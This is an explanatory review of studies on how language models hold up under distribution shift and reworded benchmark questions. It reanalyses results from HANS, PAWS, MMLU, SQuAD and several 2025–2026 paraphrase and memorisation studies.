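Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared five models on both:

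| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, more accurate models held up better. The gap between scores on familiar text and on HANS shrank from 22 points for BERT-base to 12 for RoBERTa-large. The model without pretraining had a gap of only 18 points because it scored near chance on HANS. On PAWS, pretraining raised scores on familiar text by 6 to 9 points but hardly changed scores on shifted text, so the pretrained models had larger gaps.

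MNLI has 393,000 training examples, and in 727 of them the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed examples of this kind, starting with those that had the most overlap. As they removed more, the pretrained models' scores on HANS fell towards chance. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause this drop. Pretraining let the models learn from the few examples that contradicted the word-overlap cue, but it hadn't taught them to ignore the cue without those examples.

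Those examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's score on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its score on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the MNLI score levelled off would have produced a less robust model. Longer training had the opposite effect on Camelyon17.

QQP has only 247 examples that contradict its cue, and PAWS is harder to learn. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex parse trees. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each, the models quickly reached 100 percent on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 percent on PAWS. Training on related datasets at the same time improved scores on both test sets without lowering scores on the familiar data.

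### Does learning from fewer examples bring robustness?

If models pick up misleading cues from their task's training data, those that need less of it might be more robust. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on 14 datasets. They tried three changes, each of which let a model reach a given familiar score with fewer examples, and then compared shifted scores at equal familiar scores:

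| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing the task as a prompt during fine-tuning | More robust with few examples | More robust with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little difference | More robust | Little difference |
| More pretraining text | More robust | More robust | Little difference |

The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. The table shows averages, and individual pairs of datasets could differ. When Liu and colleagues trained on the single sentences of SST-2 and tested on the full reviews of IMDb, larger models did better on the short texts but not on the long ones, so their effective robustness was lower.

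Larger models also failed to solve many of the standard tests. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. On 14 pairs, at least one model scored over 90 percent on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on shifted data. Gupta and colleagues think those pairs are of little further use for studying robustness.

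Accuracy still fell sharply between many other pairs of familiar and new datasets. Among models that scored at least 85 percent on familiar data, the best score on PAWS was 50.9. On HANS, the best score was 98.9 for one of the three types of sentence pair and about 70 for the other two. Several of these tests were built to expose a weakness, so they are weaker evidence of how models handle ordinary changes of topic or genre.

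### More recent language models

It is harder to decide which data count as familiar to a large language model, because it learns from such varied text. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) demonstrates the problem using image models trained on two different collections. Which models seemed more robust depended on which collection's test set was treated as familiar. The paper proposes predicting a model's score on shifted data from its scores on both test sets.

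Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how much the training text matters, using over 6,000 saved versions of language models. They measured loss (here negative log-likelihood) and found that losses on two datasets *x* and *y* follow

*L*ᵧ ≈ *K*(*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^*κ* + *E*ᵧ.

Here *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses the models could reach, and *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve substantially, while changing the architecture, size or training settings had little effect. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss will therefore tend to have about the same loss on other tasks. But a lower loss doesn't always bring more right answers. On one science test, a model's losses followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above guessing.

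A positive relation also appears in accuracy on BOSS, a benchmark with five language tasks, according to the survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). But a good result on one shifted dataset may not carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar dataset. The next table gives the models' scores on familiar data, along with averages calculated from their results on the six other inference datasets. Guessing would score 50 on every dataset.

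| Model | MNLI | Six shifted sets | SNLI | Six shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6 | 54.5 | 94.2 | 57.3 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7 | 56.3 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| OPT 13B | 87.3 | 58.0 | 95.3 | 56.5 |
| OPT 30B | 89.0 | 59.6 | 96.1 | 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.1 | 56.9 | 90.6 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 61.2 | 53.4 | 80.4 | 55.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87.4 | 64.6 | 98.0 | 67.9 |

Models that scored higher on familiar text tended to score higher on shifted text, with a correlation of about 0.6 for both training sets. They also tended to lose more points between the two, unlike the question-answering models tested on Amazon reviews. The weakest model, OLMo 2 13B, scored only 61.2 on MNLI, so it had few points to lose before reaching the level of guessing.

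The averages hide large differences. After training on MNLI, OPT 30B and OLMo 2 32B had similar familiar scores, but OPT led by 21 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, and trailed by 18 on PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues therefore checked, at many points during each training run, whether a model that did better on one shifted set than its familiar score predicted also did so on another. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even for the same two datasets in different models. It didn't grow stronger with model size.

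OPT and OLMo 2 are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't rule out that these two had seen some of the test sets in pretraining. Their results don't refute the broad positive relation, but they give little reason to expect one robustness score to describe how well a model handles every kind of new text.

### Why a rising line doesn't rule out a trade-off

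The line describes ordinary models, and robust training can move a model off it. In the earlier example, where the shift halves the odds, an ordinary model that scores 90 percent on familiar data scores 81.8 percent on shifted data. Suppose robust training changes these scores to 86 and 83 percent. The model loses 4 points on familiar data and gains 1.2 on shifted data, which is a training-level trade-off. Among ordinary models, however, higher scores on familiar data still go with higher scores on shifted data.

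A rising line can also occur alongside larger drops from high-scoring datasets, because each line compares many models on one dataset, while the dataset-level claim compares one model across datasets. The results for MNLI and SNLI show both patterns. All seven models scored higher on SNLI than on MNLI, and all seven also lost more points between SNLI and the six shifted sets. For OPT 30B, the drop was 35.9 points from SNLI and 29.4 from MNLI.

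Nearly all of that difference comes from the higher starting score, since OPT 30B did about equally well on the shifted sets after either kind of training. Six of the seven models had a higher average score on the shifted sets after training on SNLI than after training on MNLI. Choosing MNLI for its smaller drop would therefore usually have produced a slightly worse model for new text.

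## Do today's language models lose most where they score highest?

Most language models lose some points when researchers reword test questions, but the benchmark with the highest scores often isn't the one with the largest drop. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, better models lose more points, but usually a smaller share of what they score above what guessing would earn.

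These tests measure a model's answers, not the syntax encoded in its vectors, so they are only indirect evidence for or against what the six-corpus study suggested about syntax.

### Changing the words or changing the structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. They used 15,858 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a passage. The third benchmark, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases written by physicians. Another language model grades the answers against 1,337 criteria, for up to 50 points per case.

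For the *lexical* version, the language model Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to keep the meaning and the technical terms. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. On MMLU, it reworded the answer options along with the question.

The *syntactic* version keeps the words but changes the sentence structure. A parser identified the subject, object and clauses of each sentence, and fixed rules determined which changes were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama-3.3-70B then made one of these changes. For example, a question that first stated that Abraham Maslow proposed an idea was rewritten to start with the idea, followed by "proposed by Abraham Maslow".

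Kostić and colleagues tested each model on one lexical and one syntactic version of the questions, and did not search for the rewordings that would lower scores most. For each model, they used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of the 23 models. The researchers also compared scores across all the models with a Wilcoxon test and found a shift on every benchmark for both kinds of rewording.

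### The highest-scoring benchmark

The table shows AMEGA scores on a 100-point scale. The mean clean scores and the last column are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Benchmark | Mean clean score | Lexical drop | Syntactic drop | Correlation of lexical drop with model size | Correlation of lexical drop with clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 85.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
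| MMLU | 67.3 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| AMEGA | 66.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | −0.67 | −0.60 |

When words are replaced with synonyms, scores fall less than half as many points on SQuAD as on MMLU, even though SQuAD has the highest clean score. This is evidence against the dataset-level claim. All 23 models scored higher on SQuAD than on MMLU, and 20 of them dropped fewer points on SQuAD. The other three were the weakest models on MMLU, so their scores there had little room to fall. Scoring SQuAD by exact match instead of F1 lowers its mean clean score to 73.4 and raises the drop to 4.2 points, but doesn't change the order. MMLU and AMEGA have almost the same mean score, yet the drop on MMLU is three times as large.

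Syntactic changes lower scores by more points on SQuAD than on MMLU, as the dataset-level claim predicts. As a share of the score above guessing, however, the loss is slightly smaller on SQuAD (3.2 percent) than on MMLU (3.9 percent).

The lexical comparison isn't quite fair, because the synonym substitution changed the wording of the correct answer on MMLU but not on SQuAD. In one MMLU question, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of Maslow's theory, so someone who knows the theory might hesitate over the second. The instruction to keep technical terms evidently didn't always work.

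### Better models on MMLU

Kostić and colleagues stress that larger models lost more on MMLU, and suggest that a top-scoring model might simply be the best at overfitting the benchmark's language. But coupling would make better models lose more points even if all were equally fragile. Dividing each drop by the score above the guessing level of 25 percent removes most of this effect:

| Model | Clean score | Lexical drop | Share of above-chance score lost |
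|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Gemma-3-270M | 13.3 | −0.3 | – |

Twenty-one of the models lost between 15 and 24 percent of their above-chance score, and higher-scoring models tended to lose less (a correlation of about −0.6). The percentage lost isn't meaningful for the other two models. Llama-3.2-1B started less than a point above chance and ended just below it. Gemma-3-270M started far below chance, probably because it often fails to give an answer in the required form.

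The correlation of 0.94 between clean score and absolute drop also depends heavily on the weakest models. Among the 18 models that scored above 60, the correlation is 0.44.

A different scale can restore the original order, as in the earlier examples. In log-odds, GPT-OSS-120b lost 0.65 and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.28. But GPT-OSS-120b still had the highest score of all 23 models on the reworded questions, 76.4, compared with 51.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. The ranking of models hardly changed. Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.98 between the original and lexical versions of MMLU.

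The results on the other two benchmarks count more clearly against the model-level claim. On AMEGA, better models lost fewer points, even though coupling tends to make them lose more. On SQuAD, the clean score and the drop were unrelated across all 23 models. Without Gemma-3-270M, which scored only 36, the correlation between them is −0.44.

### The Chameleon test

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, state the link between high scores and fragility most directly. Their method, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, uses a language model to reword the questions but leaves the answer options unchanged. Of the 32 models they tested on MMLU, the 27 open ones lost an average of 2.15 percent of their right answers under the milder of two rewordings, and higher-scoring models generally lost a larger percentage. Cohen-Inger and colleagues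 take this as a sign that high scorers may be relying on the benchmark's phrasing.

These are relative drops, which guessing still distorts. Suppose two models each lose 4 percent of their score above 25, the score expected from guessing. One falls from 30 to 29.8 and the other from 75 to 73. The relative drop is 0.7 percent for the weak model and 2.7 percent for the strong one, even though they are equally fragile.

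The open models' results don't settle the claim once they are corrected for guessing. Three of the 27 rows contain inconsistent figures and have to be left out. One shows Gemma-12B's accuracy rising from 68.71 to 68.77 but also records 320 fewer right answers, and several of its other figures are identical to GLM-9B's. In the remaining 24 rows, the correlation between the clean score and the share of above-chance score lost is about 0.2. Without Qwen-1.5B, a weak model that lost an unusually large share, it is about 0.7.

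The five GPT models in the study don't fit the claim. The best of them, GPT-5-mini, scored 90.6 and lost the smallest share of its right answers (2.4%). The two lowest scorers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, lost the most (3.5% and 3.1%). Cohen-Inger and colleagues also note that the newer models held up better.

They also tested six open models on GPQA, a newer and harder set of 546 science questions. With the mildest rewording, five of the six lost between 4 and 15 percent of their right answers. Gemma-2B scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU (34 against 47) but lost a larger share of its right answers (15 percent against 2). However, two of the six models scored below 25, and GPQA has too few questions to measure small drops precisely.

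GPT-4.1-nano appears in both this study and that of Kostić and colleagues, with almost the same clean score on MMLU (69.7 and 69.9). It lost 2.2 points when only the question changed and 7.8 when synonyms also replaced words in the answer options. It lost 2.0 points with syntactic changes. The two teams used different models and instructions for the rewording, so changes to the answer options may not explain the entire gap. Still, the comparison suggests that they cause much of the large lexical drop on MMLU.

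### Paraphrased science questions

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) compared two sets of school science questions, the easy ARC-Easy (300 questions) and the hard ARC-Challenge (299). Two seven-billion-parameter models each answered questions paraphrased by the other, with the answer options unchanged.

Mistral fell from 84 to 74 percent on the easy set and from 75 to 69 on the hard one. Qwen2.5 fell 6 points from 90 on the easy set and 7 points from 89 on the hard one. Only Mistral's results fit the dataset-level claim, and with 300 questions the four-point difference between its two drops could easily be chance.

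The two models can't be compared fairly. Mistral answered Qwen's paraphrases and Qwen answered Mistral's, so Mistral's larger drop may reflect Qwen's skill at paraphrasing. Navarro Carranza also inspected some paraphrases and found that the paraphrasing model had sometimes added or left out information.

A much larger test covered 34 models and about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of original and paraphrased ones. The models' rankings stayed nearly the same on all six benchmarks, with *τ* above 0.9.

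Lunardi and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question. More accurate models were more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). The researchers found it puzzling that the most consistent small models were also the most often wrong.

The negative correlation probably arises because some of these models' answers barely depended on the questions. Six of them averaged 24 percent and had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, as would happen if each always chose the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but scores about as well as guessing. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether accuracy makes small models fragile.

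Of the benchmarks, SciQ had the highest average accuracy (71 percent) and the smallest share of questions to which a model gave three or more different answers. That small share follows partly from the high accuracy, as with the agreement measure discussed earlier.

### Questions that no longer name their subject

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, an ordinary paraphrase and one that used *indirect reference*, describing people or things instead of naming them.

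| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

The two best models lost the most, and with indirect reference they also lost a larger share of their above-chance score than DeepSeek-V3 did (25 and 28 percent against 15). This gives some support to the model-level claim. But indirect reference also makes a question harder, because the model must first work out who or what the description refers to, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model depended on the original wording.

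GPT-4o's improvement is probably an error. Every other score in the table corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 96, but the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit only a total of 102 questions. A separate breakdown by subject gives the six models an average original score of 66.0, but the scores in the table average 61.5. If the breakdown and the other four models' scores are right, the two GPT models must have averaged about 69 percent on the original versions of the 96 questions. They would then have lost about 12 points together on the paraphrases and 15 on the indirect versions. The average drop with indirect reference across all six models would be 11.5 points, not the 7.0 that Reddy and Karmakar report in their summary.

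DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2 is also odd, since it is close to guessing and far below the other models' scores. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the model had memorised the ideas behind MMLU without the exact wording. A simpler possibility is that their program failed to extract the model's answers, which come after long reasoning. That would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly in another of their tests, while the other five models often did. Either way, DeepSeek-R1's small drop isn't evidence of robustness.

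### Could memorised wording link high scores to large drops?

Benchmarks such as MMLU have been on the web for years, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 percent of the questions, but one has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, which it recognises by their wording. On the original test, it gets right the 30 percent of that fifth that it would otherwise have missed, so it scores 76 percent. It drops to 70 percent when the questions are reworded, while the other model scores 70 percent on both versions. Memorisation then explains both the higher score and the larger drop, and the first model really is more sensitive to rewording.

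This only works if the memory depends on the wording. To test whether it does, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depends on a fact that a key in the task identifies but that nobody can work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their performance on each task, since only one copy had been trained on its fact.

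Across two models and two programming languages, training on the facts raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, with gains ranging from 3.2 to 10.7. The average gain was still 6.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, but fell to 4.1 when the tasks used a different database layout or programming interface. The memorised answers thus inflated the clean and perturbed scores by almost the same amount, so they caused almost no drop between the two.

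The reworded tasks apparently kept their keys, which makes them easier to recall than ordinary questions. But *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found a similar effect with real benchmarks, where a 13-billion-parameter model scored very high when reworded test questions remained in its training data. A model can therefore have memorised a benchmark and still show no drop when researchers paraphrase it.

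Some evidence that models have memorised test material comes from asking them to fill in a hidden part of a question. Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5 percent of 513 MMLU questions as memorised, on average, because the model restored a hidden word or at least half the words of a wrong answer option. They compared this with random guessing, which almost never restores a hidden word, but language models are good at guessing a missing word from its context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that many correct guesses on sentence-pair benchmarks came from copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the success rate fell from 43–70 percent to 23–35 percent.

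Newly written questions make a better baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 restored hidden answer options much less often on new questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests the models had memorised some of the older material, but it doesn't show how much their scores depend on memorisation.

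### The models that fell furthest

High scorers fell most sharply on questions about long documents. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions in two long-document benchmarks and tested nine models. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B tied for first place with 83 percent on the original questions, then fell to 50 and 58 percent on the reworded ones. Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80 percent and took first place.

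Coupling can't produce such a reversal. Fang and colleagues attribute it to memorisation, but their other tests don't identify the same models. When they removed the documents, so that only prior knowledge could help, Phi-4 answered 35 percent of the questions correctly and the two Qwen3 models answered 27 and 28 percent.

They also changed questions on the other benchmark, HotpotQA, to contradict the originals, and counted how often a model still gave the old answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so most often (40 percent of cases) and Phi-4 did so in 34 percent, yet these were the only two models that improved when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. Across the eight models with both results, those that gave the old answer more often tended to lose less from rewording (a correlation of −0.81). If giving the old answer indicated memorised wording, the correlation should be positive.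 But it may be a poor indicator, since the documents still contained the old answer and a model could have picked it from there by reading carelessly.

A rise of 17 points is also hard to explain by memorisation. Rewording may have made some questions clearer or changed the form of the answers. Fang and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, which rejects a correct answer if it is phrased differently.

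### Memory, arithmetic or a bad paraphrase

Faulty rewordings are hard to tell from arithmetic, because both make better models lose more points. Suppose a rewording spoils a fraction *f* of the questions so badly that every model has to guess. On a test with four options, a model with clean score *C* then loses

*f* × (*C* − 25) points.

All models lose the same share of their above-chance score, as they would if they were all equally fragile. To explain the average loss of 7.7 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms would need to have spoiled about 18 percent of the questions. That seems high for changes to the questions alone. When Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked their rewordings with another language model, they found errors or insufficient similarity in 1 to 2 percent, which they corrected. A rate of 18 percent is less implausible when the options change too,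 as "Ladder of necessities" illustrates.

The best check for faulty rewordings is to have people who know the subject answer both the original and reworded questions. If their scores drop as much as the models' scores, the rewordings are to blame. Cohen-Inger and colleagues manually reviewed about a fifth of their MMLU questions and found small drops. Lunardi and colleagues planned manual checks but hadn't yet done them. Comparing one rewording with another is not enough, because both may contain mistakes.

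If the drop comes instead from memorised wording, it should be larger on questions that were in the training data than on equally difficult ones that weren't, and it should disappear on questions written after the model's training. It should also change the ranking of models, unless they have all memorised about the same amount. In Kostić and colleagues' study, the ranking of models on MMLU barely changed, so differences in memorisation probably explain little of the difference in scores there.

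Reddy and Karmakar argue that accuracy fell most in the subjects whose questions are easiest to find online, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Law and ethics had the largest drops, at 19.8 points each. The most exposed category in the paper's own web search, however, was science and technical subjects (18.1 percent of questions flagged), and the three tested subjects from that category lost only 5 to 14 points. Reddy and Karmakar link ethics to high exposure by citing results for philosophy, where the search flagged six of only nine questions.

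Benchmark age doesn't settle the question either. Lunardi and colleagues found that on older benchmarks, more models scored higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, as would be expected from memorisation, but the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and not significant. In the Chameleon test, relative drops were larger on the newer benchmark.

A stronger experiment would use new questions, each in two equally good wordings. The researchers would pick one wording at random as the "original" and train one of two copies of a model on it. Any drop in the other copy's score after switching wordings would reflect chance or ordinary sensitivity to phrasing, and the extra drop in the trained copy's score would measure the effect of memorising the wording. Singh's experiment is close to this design, and its extra drop was near zero.

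### Models in use in late 2026

Most of the models in these paraphrase tests date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models in November 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7. But they deleted words instead of rewording the text, so their results concern the effect of missing information more than sensitivity to phrasing.

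Their comparison of MNLI with the harder ANLI, described earlier for one model, also covers the newer models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9 on MNLI and 75.2 on ANLI. Without nouns, it kept 63 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 29 percent on ANLI, losing about 21 and 30 points respectively.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the only model that scored higher on ANLI (77.9) than on MNLI (71.8). It also lost more on ANLI, about 28 points compared with 22 on MNLI. Taken alone, Grok's results fit the claim that models lose most where they score highest, but Qwen's contradict it. Both models lost more on ANLI, so the larger loss there probably has more to do with how ANLI was written than with how well a model scores on it. Grok was tested on only 400 questions per benchmark.

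Memorisation doesn't seem to explain why models kept more of their performance on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text and found the first sentence or passage for 72 percent of items in ANLI's first round, but only 21 percent of MNLI items. Across 80 comparisons, models kept no more of their performance on items whose source text appeared in the collection than on the rest.

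They also wrote new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 items in the style of MNLI and 148 without MNLI's usual cues. All eight models scored at least 93 percent on both sets. When the researchers deleted the nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style set than on the other, although no model could have seen either set. When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed cues such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more on the other set. So which set looked more robust depended on the words removed, even though scores on the unaltered items were nearly the same.
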